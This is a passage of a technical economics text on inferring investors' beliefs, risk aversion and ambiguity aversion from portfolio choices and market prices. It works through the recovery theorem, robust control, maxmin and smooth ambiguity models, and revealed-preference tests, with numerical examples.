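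Demand for a risk-free asset is enough to solve the problem if marginal utility rises without limit as spending approaches zero, as it does with power utility. As an investor with this kind of utility borrows more, she approaches the point where her worst state would leave her with nothing. Marginal utility in that state then grows without limit while it stays finite in the others, so no combination of marginal utilities in the other states can match it. If she can also buy a risky asset that pays a different amount in every state, and that payoff determines her other income, her utility function only has to be analytic, with derivatives that are never zero.

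These results assume exact knowledge of demand. The proof requires differentiating the condition above once more for each additional state, so an observer with real data could distinguish only a few states at best. Kubler and Polemarchakis also assume that beliefs stay the same as prices change, which is doubtful when a price rise itself gives people information about the asset. With more than two dates, the observer can't separate the probabilities of two histories with the same prices, payoffs and income. However, the observer doesn't always need data on individuals. *The identification of preferences from the equilibrium prices of commodities and assets* (Kübler and Polemarchakis, 1999) shows that equilibrium prices identify everyone's preferences and beliefs if the observer sees how the prices respond to changes in who owns what.

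### Beliefs from market prices

Some economists have tried to infer beliefs from prices, without data on anyone's choices. Option prices are attractive for this because they give today's price of a dollar in each future state of the market. That price is the product of the state's probability and the pricing kernel. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, found conditions under which the two can be separated.

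He assumed that the economy moves between a finite number of states and can eventually get from any state to any other. The price in state i of a dollar next period in state j is

pᵢⱼ = δ·(hⱼ/hᵢ)·fᵢⱼ

where fᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j, δ is a discount factor and hᵢ is the marginal utility of money in state i. The important restriction is that the kernel depends on the two states only through the ratio hⱼ/hᵢ.

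Suppose the economy is either in a boom or in a recession. In a boom, a dollar next year costs 0.864 if the boom continues and 0.12 if a recession begins. In a recession, it costs 0.1536 if a boom begins and 0.768 if the recession continues. To recover the probabilities, look for an asset whose price is always the same fraction of what it would pay in the current state. An asset that pays 1 in a boom and 0.8 in a recession has this property:

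- in a boom it costs 0.864 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.96;
- in a recession it costs 0.1536 + 0.8 × 0.768 = 0.768, which is 0.96 × 0.8.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns matrices with no negative entries, guarantees that only one such asset has positive payoffs, up to scale. The discount factor is therefore 0.96, and money is worth 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much in a recession as in a boom. The probability that a boom ends is 0.12/(0.96 × 1.25) = 10%. An analyst who ignored risk aversion would divide 0.12 by the price of a sure dollar, 0.984, and get 12.2%.

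The method depends on the interest rate differing between states. Ross shows that if the rate is the same in every state, the recovered probabilities are the ones that would explain the prices if investors did not care about risk. In a finite-state version of our investor's market, where the interest rate is always 2%, the method would imply that people expect the stock to return 2%. The theorem also needs a finite set of states, so it excludes an economy that grows without limit. Ross worked through an example with random growth and constant relative risk aversion, in which he could get only two numbers from prices. These were not enough to determine the average growth rate, the risk aversion and the discount rate, even if he knew the volatility.

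Jensen, Lando and Pedersen (2019) point out that Ross's method also needs prices for every possible starting state, but today's market shows prices only for the state the economy is in now. *Generalized Recovery* instead uses today's prices for several future dates and does not require the probabilities to stay the same over time. The method works when there are more dates than states, or more dates than parameters in the pricing kernel.

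The most serious objection is to the form of the kernel. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, start from the fact that an opposite change in the kernel can offset any change in beliefs. In the example, prices would be the same if investors thought a boom had only a 5% chance of ending, but valued money in the resulting recession twice as much as Ross's method implies. Over time, the ratios of the recovered to the true probabilities multiply into a martingale, and Ross's method finds the true beliefs only if that martingale is constant.

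They describe two common cases in which the martingale is not constant. One is an economy where some shocks to consumption are permanent. The other is recursive utility, under which investors care today about their long-run prospects. In that case the martingale can vary even if consumption always returns to a fixed trend. Models based on the maxmin rule also produce a martingale that is not constant.

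To measure the effect, Borovička and colleagues used a standard model with slow-moving changes in growth and volatility and a risk aversion of 10. The recovered beliefs had lower average growth and higher volatility than the true probabilities, and were close to those inferred by ignoring risk aversion. The method therefore attributed almost all of the reward for bearing growth risk to pessimism, although the investors in the model were not pessimistic. Replacing permanent shocks with very long-lasting ones does not reliably solve the problem, because many beliefs then fit the prices almost equally well.

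Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020), in *Robust identification of investor beliefs*, estimate bounds on investors' beliefs rather than a single belief. They assume a form for investors' preferences and consider all the beliefs that would make observed returns consistent with those preferences. There are usually infinitely many, so they keep only those within a chosen statistical distance, such as relative entropy, of the probabilities that generated the data. They then calculate the lowest and highest forecasts of, say, economic growth under the remaining beliefs. Survey answers can narrow this range, because the beliefs must also agree with the forecasts people report.

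The same reasoning gives bounds for our investor. Suppose the observer estimates a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 and allows only constant beliefs with a relative entropy of at most 0.005 a year from that estimate. The Sharpe ratio she believes in is then between 0.2 and 0.4. Since γ = 15θ for her plan, her risk aversion is between 3 and 6. If she also says in a survey that she expects the stock to return 6% a year, and the observer accepts this answer, her risk aversion is 3.

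## When ambiguity aversion cannot be told from risk aversion

An investor holds less stock if she doubts her price model or if she dislikes risk more, and an observer who sees only her holding cannot tell which reason applies. Suppose she keeps a third of her wealth in the stock, and the observer knows that the interest rate is 2%, the volatility is 20% and the best estimate of the Sharpe ratio is 0.3. All five investors in the table below would hold that share. The table also gives the share each would hold at other interest rates if her view of the stock's return stayed the same.

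| Investor | Rate of 0% | Rate of 2% | Rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse: γ = 4.5, trusts the estimate | 44% | 33% | 6% |
| Pessimist: γ = 3, sure that the stock returns 6% (a Sharpe ratio of 0.2) | 50% | 33% | −8% |
| Maxmin: γ = 3, κ = 0.1 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Penalty: γ = 3, Maenhout's scaled penalty with ϑ = 1.5 | 44% | 33% | 6% |
| Log: γ = 1, entropy penalty with trust δ = 2/7 | 44% | 33% | 6% |

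The risk-averse, penalty and log investors all hold the same share of the stock, θ/(4.5σ), at every premium and volatility, because 3 + ϑ and 1 + 1/δ both equal 4.5. The pessimist and the maxmin investor hold the same share as each other as long as the estimated premium is above two percentage points. At an interest rate of 7%, the pessimist sells the stock short because she is sure it will return less than that, while the maxmin investor holds none because she thinks it could return anything from 6% to 10%.

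If the observer wrongly assumed that the maxmin investor trusts the estimate, he would infer a risk aversion of 4 when the interest rate is 0%, 4.5 when it is 2% and 9 when it is 5%. She would seem to become more risk averse whenever the premium fell.

### Doubt as a more concave utility function

The match between the log investor and the risk-averse one is exact, and the proof is short. Let q be the reference model and c the penalty per unit of relative entropy. For an action that gives utility u, define a model p* by its likelihood ratio to q:

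dp*/dq = exp(−u/c)/M, where M = E_q[exp(−u/c)]

For any other model p, the log-likelihood ratio splits into two parts:

log(dp/dq) = log(dp/dp*) + log(dp*/dq) = log(dp/dp*) − u/c − log M

Averaging under p, multiplying by c and moving E_p[u] to the left gives

E_p[u] + c·R(p, q) = c·R(p, p*) − c·log M

The opponent minimises the left side. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so the minimum is −c·log M. Ranking actions by this minimum is the same as ranking them by E_q[−exp(−u/c)], which is expected utility under the reference model with a more concave utility function.

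With log utility of wealth w, exp(−u/c) is w^(−1/c), so the new function is power utility with a risk aversion of 1 + 1/c, which is 4.5 at c = 2/7. Källblad and colleagues note this equivalence for an investor with a fixed horizon and constant trust in her estimate, but say the situation is different if her trust varies. With γ = 3 and a fixed c, the new function's relative risk aversion is 3 + 1/(cw²), which falls towards 3 as w grows. Maenhout's scaling avoids this dependence on wealth.

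Strzalecki proved that, among variational preferences, only those that use relative entropy as the penalty can be rewritten as the expected value of a transformed utility function. So no expected-utility maximizer makes all the same choices as an investor who uses maxmin or a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the reference model.

By the same algebra, the rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which allows for errors in every structured model, is maxmin with the more concave utility function −exp(−u/c). An investor who uses this rule with log utility and c = ½, and who thinks the Sharpe ratio is between 0.2 and 0.4, behaves like the maxmin investor in the table, with γ = 3 and κ = 0.1. So even the risk aversion of 3 could be partly a fear of misspecification.

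### Why the observer needs known odds

In the proof, every payoff depends on one source of uncertainty, the stock's return. An observer who sees only choices about that source learns the combined function −exp(−u/c) and cannot separate u from c. For example, the utility function

u(w) = −log(w^(−3.5) + k), with c = 1

leads to the same portfolio for every k ≥ 0, because exp(−u) is w^(−3.5) plus a constant. If k = 0 this is the log investor, with both u and c multiplied by 3.5. As k grows, she behaves more and more like the risk-averse investor even when she knows the odds.

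Gambles with known odds distinguish the two investors, because the penalty applies only when the odds are in doubt. Suppose each investor faces an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of her wealth. The log investor would give up 0.5% of her wealth to avoid the gamble if a fair coin decides it, but 2.2% if it depends on an event whose chance she only estimates at one half. The risk-averse investor would give up 2.2% in both cases.

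This is why Strzalecki's axioms need prizes that can be lotteries. If a person can bet on both known and unknown odds, an experimenter can solve for γ from the price she puts on the bet with known odds, and then for c from the price she puts on the other. The source used to find γ need not have objective odds. Strzalecki also derived the multiplier rule for two subjective sources, where the person has a single belief about each but is more averse to uncertainty about one of them. The penalty must apply to only one of the sources.

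### A random utility function for the worst case

Källblad and colleagues give a more general argument for rules other than the multiplier rule. If there is a saddle point, the investor's best strategy φ* is also best for an ordinary investor who is sure that the opponent's model Q* is true. For the maxmin investor in the table, that ordinary investor is the pessimist.

A change of probabilities then replaces the pessimistic belief with an unusual utility function. If D is the likelihood ratio of Q* to the reference model P, then for any final wealth X

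E_Q*[u(X)] = E_P[D·u(X)]

The strategy φ* is therefore also best for someone who trusts the reference model and has the random utility function D·u. For the maxmin investor, D is exp(−0.1B(T) − 0.005T), so a dollar is worth about 10% more to her after a year in which the stock's return is one standard deviation below average. A dollar is also worth more after the stock has done badly under the random utility that El Karoui and Mrad's method gives for her holding. For an investor with no final date, Källblad and colleagues also add the penalties accumulated so far to the utility function. They conclude that the class of utilities that evolve forward with the market is wide enough to represent this kind of model uncertainty.

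Nobody can write down D until the robust problem has been solved. D also changes with the market, so the random utility that reproduces the maxmin investor's behaviour in one market is not a fixed taste that she carries into the next. At an interest rate of 7%, for example, her worst case is only 0.05 below her estimate instead of 0.1. An observer who kept the D that fitted her at 2% would wrongly predict that she sells short, as the pessimist does.

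Källblad and colleagues also describe much of their argument as formal, meaning that they follow the usual rules of calculation without proving that each step is valid. The argument covers only models that agree on which events are impossible, so it does not extend to uncertain volatility. They leave open the reverse question of when an investor with a given random utility could equally be described as having a steadier utility function and doubts about the model.

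### Doubt as recursive utility

Skiadas (2003) showed in *Robust control and recursive utility* that when a person spends at many dates, an entropy penalty becomes a form of recursive utility, in which her valuation today depends on how uncertain her future valuation is. The penalty no longer reduces to a more concave utility function for each date.

Let V be the value of her plan from now on, and let S be its volatility, the amount by which V changes when B rises by one. A distortion g adds S·g to the average change in V, and the penalty adds ½cg². Completing the square gives

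S·g + ½cg² = ½c(g + S/c)² − S²/(2c)

The opponent chooses g = −S/c and the first term vanishes. Her value with a discount rate ρ and spending C is therefore

V(t) = E_t[∫ₜᵀ e^(−ρ(s−t))·(u(C) − S²/(2c)) ds]

where the expectation uses the reference model. Nothing in this argument depends on how prices move. Someone with these preferences ranks plans without uncertainty as she would if she had no doubts, because S is then zero, but a lower c makes her more averse to uncertain plans.

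She also prefers to hear news early, even if she can do nothing with it. Suppose her utility two years from now will be 1 or 0 with equal chances, she discounts by a factor of 0.9 a year, and c = 0.5. With yearly steps, the prospect is worth 0.243 to her if she learns the outcome after one year and 0.229 if she learns it after two. Discounting makes the stakes smaller when she hears early, and under an entropy penalty her worry falls more than in proportion to the stakes. With no discounting, she would not care when she heard.

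The penalty's form also affects how she invests over her life. Skiadas considers someone with log utility from spending up to a fixed date and a penalty that doesn't scale. In our market, with a discount rate of 4% and a c that makes her hold a third in stock when the end is very far away, she holds about 40% with 40 years to go and 70% with ten. A bad model can do less harm when fewer years of spending remain, but the penalty for a given distortion stays the same. An observer might take this for risk aversion that falls with age. Skiadas notes that the result depends on the form of utility chosen, and Maenhout's scaling removes it.

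Skiadas's result extends to scaled penalties, which for power utility give Epstein–Zin preferences with a risk aversion of γ + ϑ and a willingness to shift spending between dates, ψ, of 1/γ. The penalty and risk-averse investors in the table therefore both have a risk aversion of 4.5, but ψ is ⅓ for the first and 1/4.5 for the second. At an interest rate of 2%, all five investors spend 4% of their wealth a year if their discount rates are 7.5% (risk-averse), 6.7% (pessimist and maxmin), 6% (penalty) and 4% (log). A complete record of their spending and investing at these prices would not distinguish them.

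### Doubt or patience

Doubt about a model can look like patience as well as risk aversion. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) studies a consumer with quadratic utility and uncertain income who can save at a fixed gross interest rate R. If she doubts her model of income, she saves more, as she would if she were more patient.

QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, an online lecture, works through the argument. Take a consumer who trusts her model and has a discount factor β = 1/R. Her marginal utility μ then follows a random walk:

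μ(t+1) = μ(t) + a·w(t+1)

where w is a standard normal shock and a is its effect. For a consumer who doubts the model, the opponent shifts the average of w, and in the worst case

μ(t+1) = ζ·μ(t) + a·w(t+1), with ζ above 1

She saves until a dollar spent today is worth as much to her as the R dollars it would become. If her discount factor is β̂, this requires β̂·R·ζ = 1, or β̂ = β/ζ. With that lower discount factor, her impatience exactly cancels the extra saving, and she chooses the same plan as the consumer who has no doubts. If the opponent pays m·v² to shift the average of w by v, then

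β̂ = β − (a²/m)·β/(1 − β)

In QuantEcon's example, β is 0.95 and a² is 0.0227. With m = 15.15, ζ is 1.031 and β̂ is about 0.92. A statistician with 40 observations would choose wrongly between the reference model and this worst-case model 33% of the time, so the doubt is plausible. The doubt can't grow without limit, because the robust problem has no solution when m is below about 9.1.

If the doubting consumer's discount factor is held at 0.95, a consumer without doubts, with the same m and a discount factor of about 0.97, would consume and save as she does. Hansen and Sargent's equivalence result therefore means that data on consumption and investment, such as the American figures for 1970–1996 that Hansen and colleagues used, cannot determine both the discount factor and the degree of doubt. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* uses this result to model a population whose members disagree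 about the process that generates their incomes but follow the same saving rule. They would, however, put different prices on risky assets.

Miao and Rivera (2016), in *Supplement to "Robust Contracts in Continuous Time"*, compare a contracting problem in which the principal doubts the model with one that has only risk aversion, and show that the two are observationally equivalent in some cases.

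### Why the difference matters

Investors who behave alike today may behave differently once their circumstances change. The next table breaks down the cost to each investor, by her own criterion, of holding a third of her wealth in stock, in percentage points of sure yearly growth. It also gives the share of her wealth she would hold in stock if a much longer record convinced her that the Sharpe ratio is exactly 0.3.

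| Investor | Cost of risk | Cost of doubt | Share once sure of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 1.00 | 0 | 33% |
| Pessimist | 0.67 | 0 | 50% |
| Maxmin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Penalty | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Log | 0.22 | 0.78 | 150% |

Better information leaves the risk-averse investor's portfolio unchanged and makes the log investor borrow to buy stock. The last column also gives the share each investor would put into a second stock if nobody doubted its Sharpe ratio of 0.3. This stock has the same premium and volatility as the first and is independent of it. An adviser who had recorded a risk aversion of 4.5 for all five investors would recommend that each put a third of their portfolio into the second stock.

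For policy, the split between the two costs matters more than their total. Both investors regard their present portfolio as equal to a sure 3%. But insurance that smoothed out the fluctuations around the stock's true average return, without revealing that average, would be worth one percentage point a year to the risk-averse investor and 0.22 points to the log investor. The log investor would gain more from reliable data about the average.

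Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or variability?*, made this point about a whole economy. To answer a question raised by Robert Lucas, economists had used the reward for bearing risk in financial markets to estimate how much consumers would gain from a smoother economy. If most of that reward is compensation for doubt, it measures the gain from removing the doubt instead. Barillas and colleagues reinterpreted a parameter that Thomas Tallarini had treated as risk aversion as a measure of doubt about the model. They set its size using detection-error probabilities instead of experiments with gambles, and plausible values brought the price of model uncertainty close to the Hansen–Jagannathan bounds, which give the least variation in the pricing kernel that can explain observed returns.

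We can apply the same check to the log investor. Her worst-case Sharpe ratio is 0.067, which is 0.233 below her estimate, and with 25 years of data the detection-error probability is 28%. This is above the 20% that Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini treated as the lowest plausible value, so her doubts are a credible explanation of her small holding.

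## Choices that reveal the set of models

A single stock holding does not show whether an investor dislikes risk or doubts her model. The prices at which she takes no risk are more informative, because they do not depend on her risk aversion.

### Prices at which she takes no risk

Suppose next year has two possible states, and a maxmin investor thinks the chance p of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. She will have the same wealth w in both states unless she trades. A claim to a dollar costs q₁ in state 1 and q₂ in state 2, so each claim on state 1 costs her q₁/q₂ claims on state 2. A small purchase changes her expected utility in proportion to

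u′(w)·[p − (1 − p)·q₁/q₂]

She buys claims on state 1 only if this is positive even at p = 0.4, which requires a price ratio q₁/q₂ below 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. She sells them only if it is negative even at p = 0.6, which requires a ratio above 3/2. At every ratio in between, she keeps the same wealth in both states.

Marginal utility multiplies the whole expression, so it never changes the sign. An observer who finds the ends of the range, 2/3 and 3/2, can convert them into the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 knowing only that her utility function is smooth. *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade* (Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki, 2008) characterises beliefs by market behaviour in this way for preferences that allow for ambiguity.

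An investor who maximises expected utility takes no risk at only one ratio, p/(1 − p). The same is true under the multiplier and smooth rules, so an investor who takes no risk at a single ratio, rather than across a range, may still be averse to ambiguity.

Betting between two people is less informative. Suppose a second investor, who also starts with no risk, thinks the chance of state 1 is between 0.55 and 0.8. She would buy claims on state 1 at ratios below 1.22, but the first investor sells only above 1.5, so they don't bet. If her range were 0.7 to 0.8, she would buy at ratios up to 2.33 and both would gain from a bet. Seeing that two people never bet therefore shows only that their sets overlap.

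### What risky holdings add

Suppose the price ratio falls to 1/2. With log utility, the maxmin investor now buys claims until she has a third more wealth in state 1 than in state 2, because

(0.4/0.6) × (3/4) = 1/2

Her worst case is p = 0.4 because she is richer in state 1, and a small change in her holding does not alter that. She therefore behaves like someone who is sure that p is 0.4. The observer learns nothing about the top of her set, which could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. He cannot even be sure that her worst case is 0.4 unless he knows her utility function, because the same holding with γ = 2 would imply 0.47. To find the top of the set, he has to see her choose when state 1 is expensive.

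Our running investor holds a third of her wealth in stock when her estimate of the Sharpe ratio θ is 0.3. Suppose her estimate rises to 0.5, meaning that she now expects the stock to return 12%, and she raises her share to two thirds. The maxmin formula for her share, (θ − κ)/(γσ), gives two equations:

- 0.3 − κ = 0.2γ × ⅓
- 0.5 − κ = 0.2γ × ⅔

Subtracting them gives γ = 3, and then κ = 0.1. This depends on several assumptions:

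- She uses the maxmin rule and has power utility. Someone with Maenhout's scaled penalty who held a third at first would hold 56% later.
- The observer knows her estimate both times. If he thinks each estimate is 0.05 higher than it is, he will infer that κ is 0.15.
- Her ambiguity width does not change. An investor with γ = 3.75 whose κ fell from 0.05 to zero would hold the same two shares.
- She has no doubts about the volatility, and the observer knows what she thinks it is.
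- She has no other income that rises and falls with the stock.

The assumption about her estimate is the hardest to check. A pessimist with γ = 3 who is sure that the stock's expected return is 6%, and later 10%, also holds one third and then two thirds of her wealth in the stock.

An observer can infer an investor's interval of expected returns on a stock from her trades if the interest rate varies and her beliefs about the stock do not. If she buys the stock at interest rates below 6% and sells it short at rates above 10%, those two rates are the ends of her interval, and her estimate of 8% is the midpoint. But interest rates may never reach 10%, and many private investors cannot sell short, so in practice an observer will often see only the lower end.

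### Caution or a wide set?

All of this assumes that the investor considers only the worst case. But an α-maxmin investor can choose exactly like a maxmin investor with a smaller set, as with the bet on the newly listed company. If the probabilities she considers for state 1 run from 1/2 − h to 1/2 + h, the range of prices at which she takes no risk identifies only (2α − 1)h, not α and h separately. This quantity is 0.1 whether α = 1 and h = 0.1 or α = 0.75 and h = 0.2. Even an investor who thinks any probability from 0 to 1 is possible makes the same trades if her α is 0.6. In the running example, the investor's κ of 0.1 could also be a κ of 0.2 with an α of 0.75, if she mixes the worst and best cases at every instant.

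With more states, an observer can narrow down α. Suppose there are three states and utility is linear. An investor values a bet on any single state at 30 cents and a bet on any two states at 50 cents, where each bet pays $1 if it wins. No maxmin investor would value the bets this way, because if the lowest chance of each state were 0.3, the lowest chance of two states together would be at least 0.6.

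Her choices fit an α of 0.75 if she thinks each state has a chance between 0.2 and 0.6. One state is then worth 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, and two states are worth 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. An α of 0.625 with chances between 0 and 0.8 fits equally well, and it gives every other bet the same value as the first description does. The observer can rule out pure maxmin, but any α from 0.625 to 0.75 remains possible.

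Hartmann traces this multiplicity to conditions on preferences. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) describes separating α from the set of models as a central difficulty in axiomatising α-maxmin, and proposes a characterisation in which both are unique in generic cases.

### Separating perception from attitude

In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) say that a person unambiguously prefers f to g if hedging never reverses her preference. That is, she still prefers f when both are mixed with any third action, in any proportion. They prove that this ranking is a unanimity rule like Bewley's, with a unique closed, convex set of priors C, which they interpret as the ambiguity she perceives. When she values an action, she puts a weight between 0 and 1 on its worst case in C, and the weight can depend on the action.

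With finitely many states, C consists of the priors that the investor acts on at each risky position, together with their mixtures. The three-state investor acts as if the chances were 0.5 for her worst state, 0.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the best. Across every order of the states, these priors and their mixtures give each state a chance between 0.2 and 0.5. She values a bet on one state at 0.3, so its coefficient is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.2) = ⅔. A bet on two states wins with a chance between 0.5 and 0.8, and she values it at 0.5, so its coefficient is 1.

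This makes the set unique by definition, but C may differ from the set of models she would list if asked. In the two-state example, an investor with α = 0.75 and chances from 0.3 to 0.7 has a C from 0.4 to 0.6, with a coefficient of 1. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that they would attribute no ambiguity to a person who notices it but ignores it when choosing.

The observer can also control the information. Arad and Gayer (2010), in *Imprecise Datasets as a Source for Ambiguity*, credit Thibault Gajdos and co-authors with separating perception from attitude by making the information part of what people choose between. For example, an experimenter might tell an investor that the chance of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 and find that she takes no risk at price ratios from 2/3 to 3/2. She acts as if the interval were 0.4 to 0.6, which is half as wide as the one she was given, and that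 fraction measures her attitude.

Arad and Gayer object that statistical information rarely comes as a set of probabilities, and use incomplete records instead. Suppose someone remembers 100 days on a foreign stock market. The market moved by less than 4% on 80 of them, but he remembers the direction on only 30 of those, 15 up and 15 down. In their model, his belief in a small fall is

(15 + δ × 25)/100

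where 25 is half the number of days he cannot classify, and δ is his attitude. With δ = 1 he splits those days evenly and his belief is 40%, while with δ = 0 he ignores them and it is 15%. An observer who knows the records can solve for δ.

Klibanoff, Mukerji and Kyoungwon Seo proposed a test that uses repeated events. Suppose the two-state situation recurs indefinitely, and the investor regards all repetitions as alike. The observer offers her a bet that pays $1 if state 1 occurs more than 65% of the time in the long run. If she is a maxmin investor with chances from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet is worth nothing to her. If she has α = 0.75 and chances from 0.3 to 0.7, it is worth 25 cents. These two investors make the same choices about any single occurrence, but they value the long-run bet differently. Nobody can settle such a bet exactly, so an experimenter would have to use a long but finite series.

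### Recovering the smooth rule from demand

The smooth rule has no range of prices at which the investor stays out, so an observer has to use other features of her demand. In Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025), *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, an investor spends some money today, buys assets and spends the rest later. She works out, for each probability law she considers, the sure amount that is as good as her portfolio. She then maximises

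v(x₀) + β·E_μ[v(sure amount)]

where x₀ is her spending today, β is the discount factor and μ gives the weights on the laws. Her utility function u for risk determines the sure amounts, and she is averse to ambiguity if v is more concave than u. The observer sees her demand at all prices and has a list of candidate laws, which may include some that she ignores. He recovers the rest in four steps:

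1. If she holds only the safe asset and spends equal amounts at both dates, the price she will pay today for a dollar later is β.
2. The way the price she will pay for the safe asset changes with her spending today gives v, just as it gave Kubler and Polemarchakis the utility function under expected utility.
3. Her choice between the safe asset and an ambiguity-free asset gives u. An ambiguity-free asset is risky, but its payoffs have the same distribution under every law, like a bet on red in Ellsberg's three-colour urn.
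4. Her demand for an ambiguous asset gives μ, by the argument that Kubler and Polemarchakis used for the probabilities of states. There is now one term for each law, and these terms have to be linearly independent.

The method fails if the assets do not reveal enough. Suppose an investor with log utility can buy only one asset. Under one law it pays 1 or 4 with equal chances, and under another it pays 0.5 or 8, also with equal chances. Under either law a unit is as good to her as a sure payoff of 2, so she doesn't care which law is true and her demand contains no information about μ.

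The third step also requires an asset that may not exist. Polemarchakis and colleagues note that an asset with a different payoff in every state cannot be ambiguity-free, and most shares are of this kind. For a version of the smooth rule that uses u for spending over time as well as for risk, they instead need an asset whose average payoff and average squared payoff are each the same under every law but one. Suppose the average payoff is ½ under the exceptional law and ⅔ under the others. If she values a first small purchase at 0.625 units of the safe asset, her weight on the exceptional law is (0.667 − 0.625)/0.167, or 25%.

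The observer also needs to check that the model fits. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2017), in *The identification of attitudes towards ambiguity and risk from asset demand*, give examples in which a method designed for expected utility recovers a natural-looking utility function from demand generated by other preferences, but the function does not reproduce the choices. They therefore provide a test for finite data and show that the preferences it constructs approach the true ones as observations become denser.

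### The ambiguity implied by a portfolio

An observer with only one portfolio can still ask how much ambiguity aversion would be needed to explain it. Hara and Honda (2018), in *Implied Ambiguity*, answer this for the smooth rule when returns are normally distributed and the investor is unsure of their averages. She has constant absolute risk aversion a, and the best amounts to hold are

x = (1/a)·(Σ + ηΣ_M)⁻¹·m

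Here m is the vector of expected returns above the interest rate, Σ is the covariance matrix of returns, and Σ_M is the part of Σ that comes from uncertainty about mean returns. η measures the investor's aversion to ambiguity relative to her aversion to risk. If η is zero, all investors hold risky assets in the same proportions, whatever their risk aversion, and this mix has the highest available Sharpe ratio.

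Doubling η and halving Σ_M leaves the portfolio unchanged, so the observer cannot find both. Hara and Honda look for the smallest η that can explain the portfolio under any a and any possible Σ_M, and call it the portfolio's implied ambiguity. It is

η = 2s/(1 − s), where s = √(1 − (S/S*)²)

S is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio and S* is the highest available. Suppose an investor can buy two independent stocks with equal Sharpe ratios and volatilities, but holds only one. Then S/S* is 0.71, and her implied ambiguity η is 4.8. This η explains her choice if she attributes most of the ambiguity to the stock she leaves out.

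Hara and Honda applied the formula to six groups of American shares, sorted by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value, using monthly returns from 1926 to 2017.

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio relative to the best | Implied ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by market value | 0.59 | 8.25 |
| Weighted by number of companies | 0.61 | 7.50 |
| Lowest variance | 0.57 | 9.30 |

The best portfolio, which serves as the benchmark, invests 307% of the money in one group of small companies and sells short 310% in another. Such extreme positions are probably due partly to chance in the sample, which would make S* too high and exaggerate the implied ambiguity. Hara and Honda do not calculate the sampling error, and they say that one cannot rely much on the numbers without it.

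Any portfolio with an expected return above the interest rate is optimal for some value of η, so finding such a value is not evidence of ambiguity aversion. Hara and Honda consider an η of 8 unreasonably high, and expect transaction costs and incomplete markets to explain part of the gap.

### Other reasons for staying out

An investor who holds no stock over a range of prices need not have a set of priors. She may instead have rank-dependent utility, which means she knows the odds but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Suppose each of two states has a known chance of one half, and she gives a weight of 0.6 to the one in which she is poorer. She then takes no risk at price ratios from 2/3 to 3/2, just like a maxmin investor with chances from 0.4 to 0.6. Ghirardato and colleagues warn that their method counts every departure from the independence axiom as ambiguity, so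 it would wrongly attribute ambiguity to her. A bet on a fair coin can distinguish the two investors, because she is as reluctant to take it as she is to bet on the stock, while the maxmin investor isn't.

Trading costs also keep people out of the stock market. If buying and selling each cost 1% of the amount traded, an investor with a one-year horizon buys stock only if the premium exceeds two percentage points, the same threshold as for κ = 0.1 with a volatility of 20%. Over four years, the cost is spread out and the threshold falls to half a point a year.

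A participation cost is a fixed cost of holding any stock, such as an account fee or the time it takes to learn about shares. The investor in the running example, if she has no doubts, gains the equivalent of 1.5% of her wealth a year from holding stock, so a cost of $150 a year keeps her out if she has less than $10,000. If she has $50,000, she enters once the premium exceeds 2.7 points, and her stock holding jumps from zero to 22% of her wealth.

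The table compares these explanations. For the rank-dependent investor, the random part of the return over the whole horizon is modeled as a coin toss, with a weight of 0.6 on the worse outcome.

| Explanation | Stays out even when odds are known | Premium needed, one-year horizon | Premium needed, four-year horizon | First purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, κ = 0.1 | no | 2 points | 2 points | small |
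| Rank-dependent utility | yes | 4 points | 2 points | small |
| Trading costs of 1% each way | yes | 2 points | 0.5 points | small |
| Participation cost of $150 a year, wealth of $50,000 | yes | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 22% of wealth |

The investor's starting position is another test. If the premium falls to one point, a maxmin investor with κ = 0.1 sells all her stock. An investor who faces only trading costs keeps some, although she would not have bought any if she had started with cash. Bewley's agent also tends to keep what she has, but waiving the trading fees would change only the behaviour of the investor who did not trade because of them.

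## Testing and estimating from a limited number of choices

An observer of real investors rarely sees a whole plan or a full demand function. He may have 20 or 50 choices, some of them careless. With data like these he can work in four steps:

1. Collect choices at prices that vary widely while the investor's beliefs stay the same.
2. Test whether any utility function and beliefs could explain the choices under a given decision rule.
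3. If the rule passes, or nearly passes, estimate the utility function and the beliefs.
4. Check how well the estimates predict choices that he held back, and whether very different estimates fit just as well.

Most tests use choices between claims that each pay a dollar in one state of the world. An ordinary portfolio is equivalent to a bundle of such claims. Suppose the stock will either rise 28% or fall 12% over the year, the bank pays 2%, and our investor puts half of her $100 in the stock and the rest in the bank. She will end up with $115 or $95. The only prices consistent with both the stock and the bank are 34 cents today for a dollar in the good state and 64 cents for a dollar in the bad state. If the interest rate rises to 5%, the ratio of the first price to the second rises from 0.54 to 0.74, so changes in the interest rate provide the price variation the tests need.

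An experimenter can also vary which states people bet on. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, used three states and had people bet sometimes on state 1 against the other two and sometimes on states 1 and 2 against the third. A single belief has to explain both kinds of choice.

### Two choices that no single belief explains

Suppose an investor makes these two choices.

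| Choice | Price of $1 in state 1 | Price of $1 in state 2 | Buys for state 1 | Buys for state 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40¢ | 50¢ | $40 | $60 | $46 |
| B | 48¢ | 40¢ | $50 | $40 | $40 |

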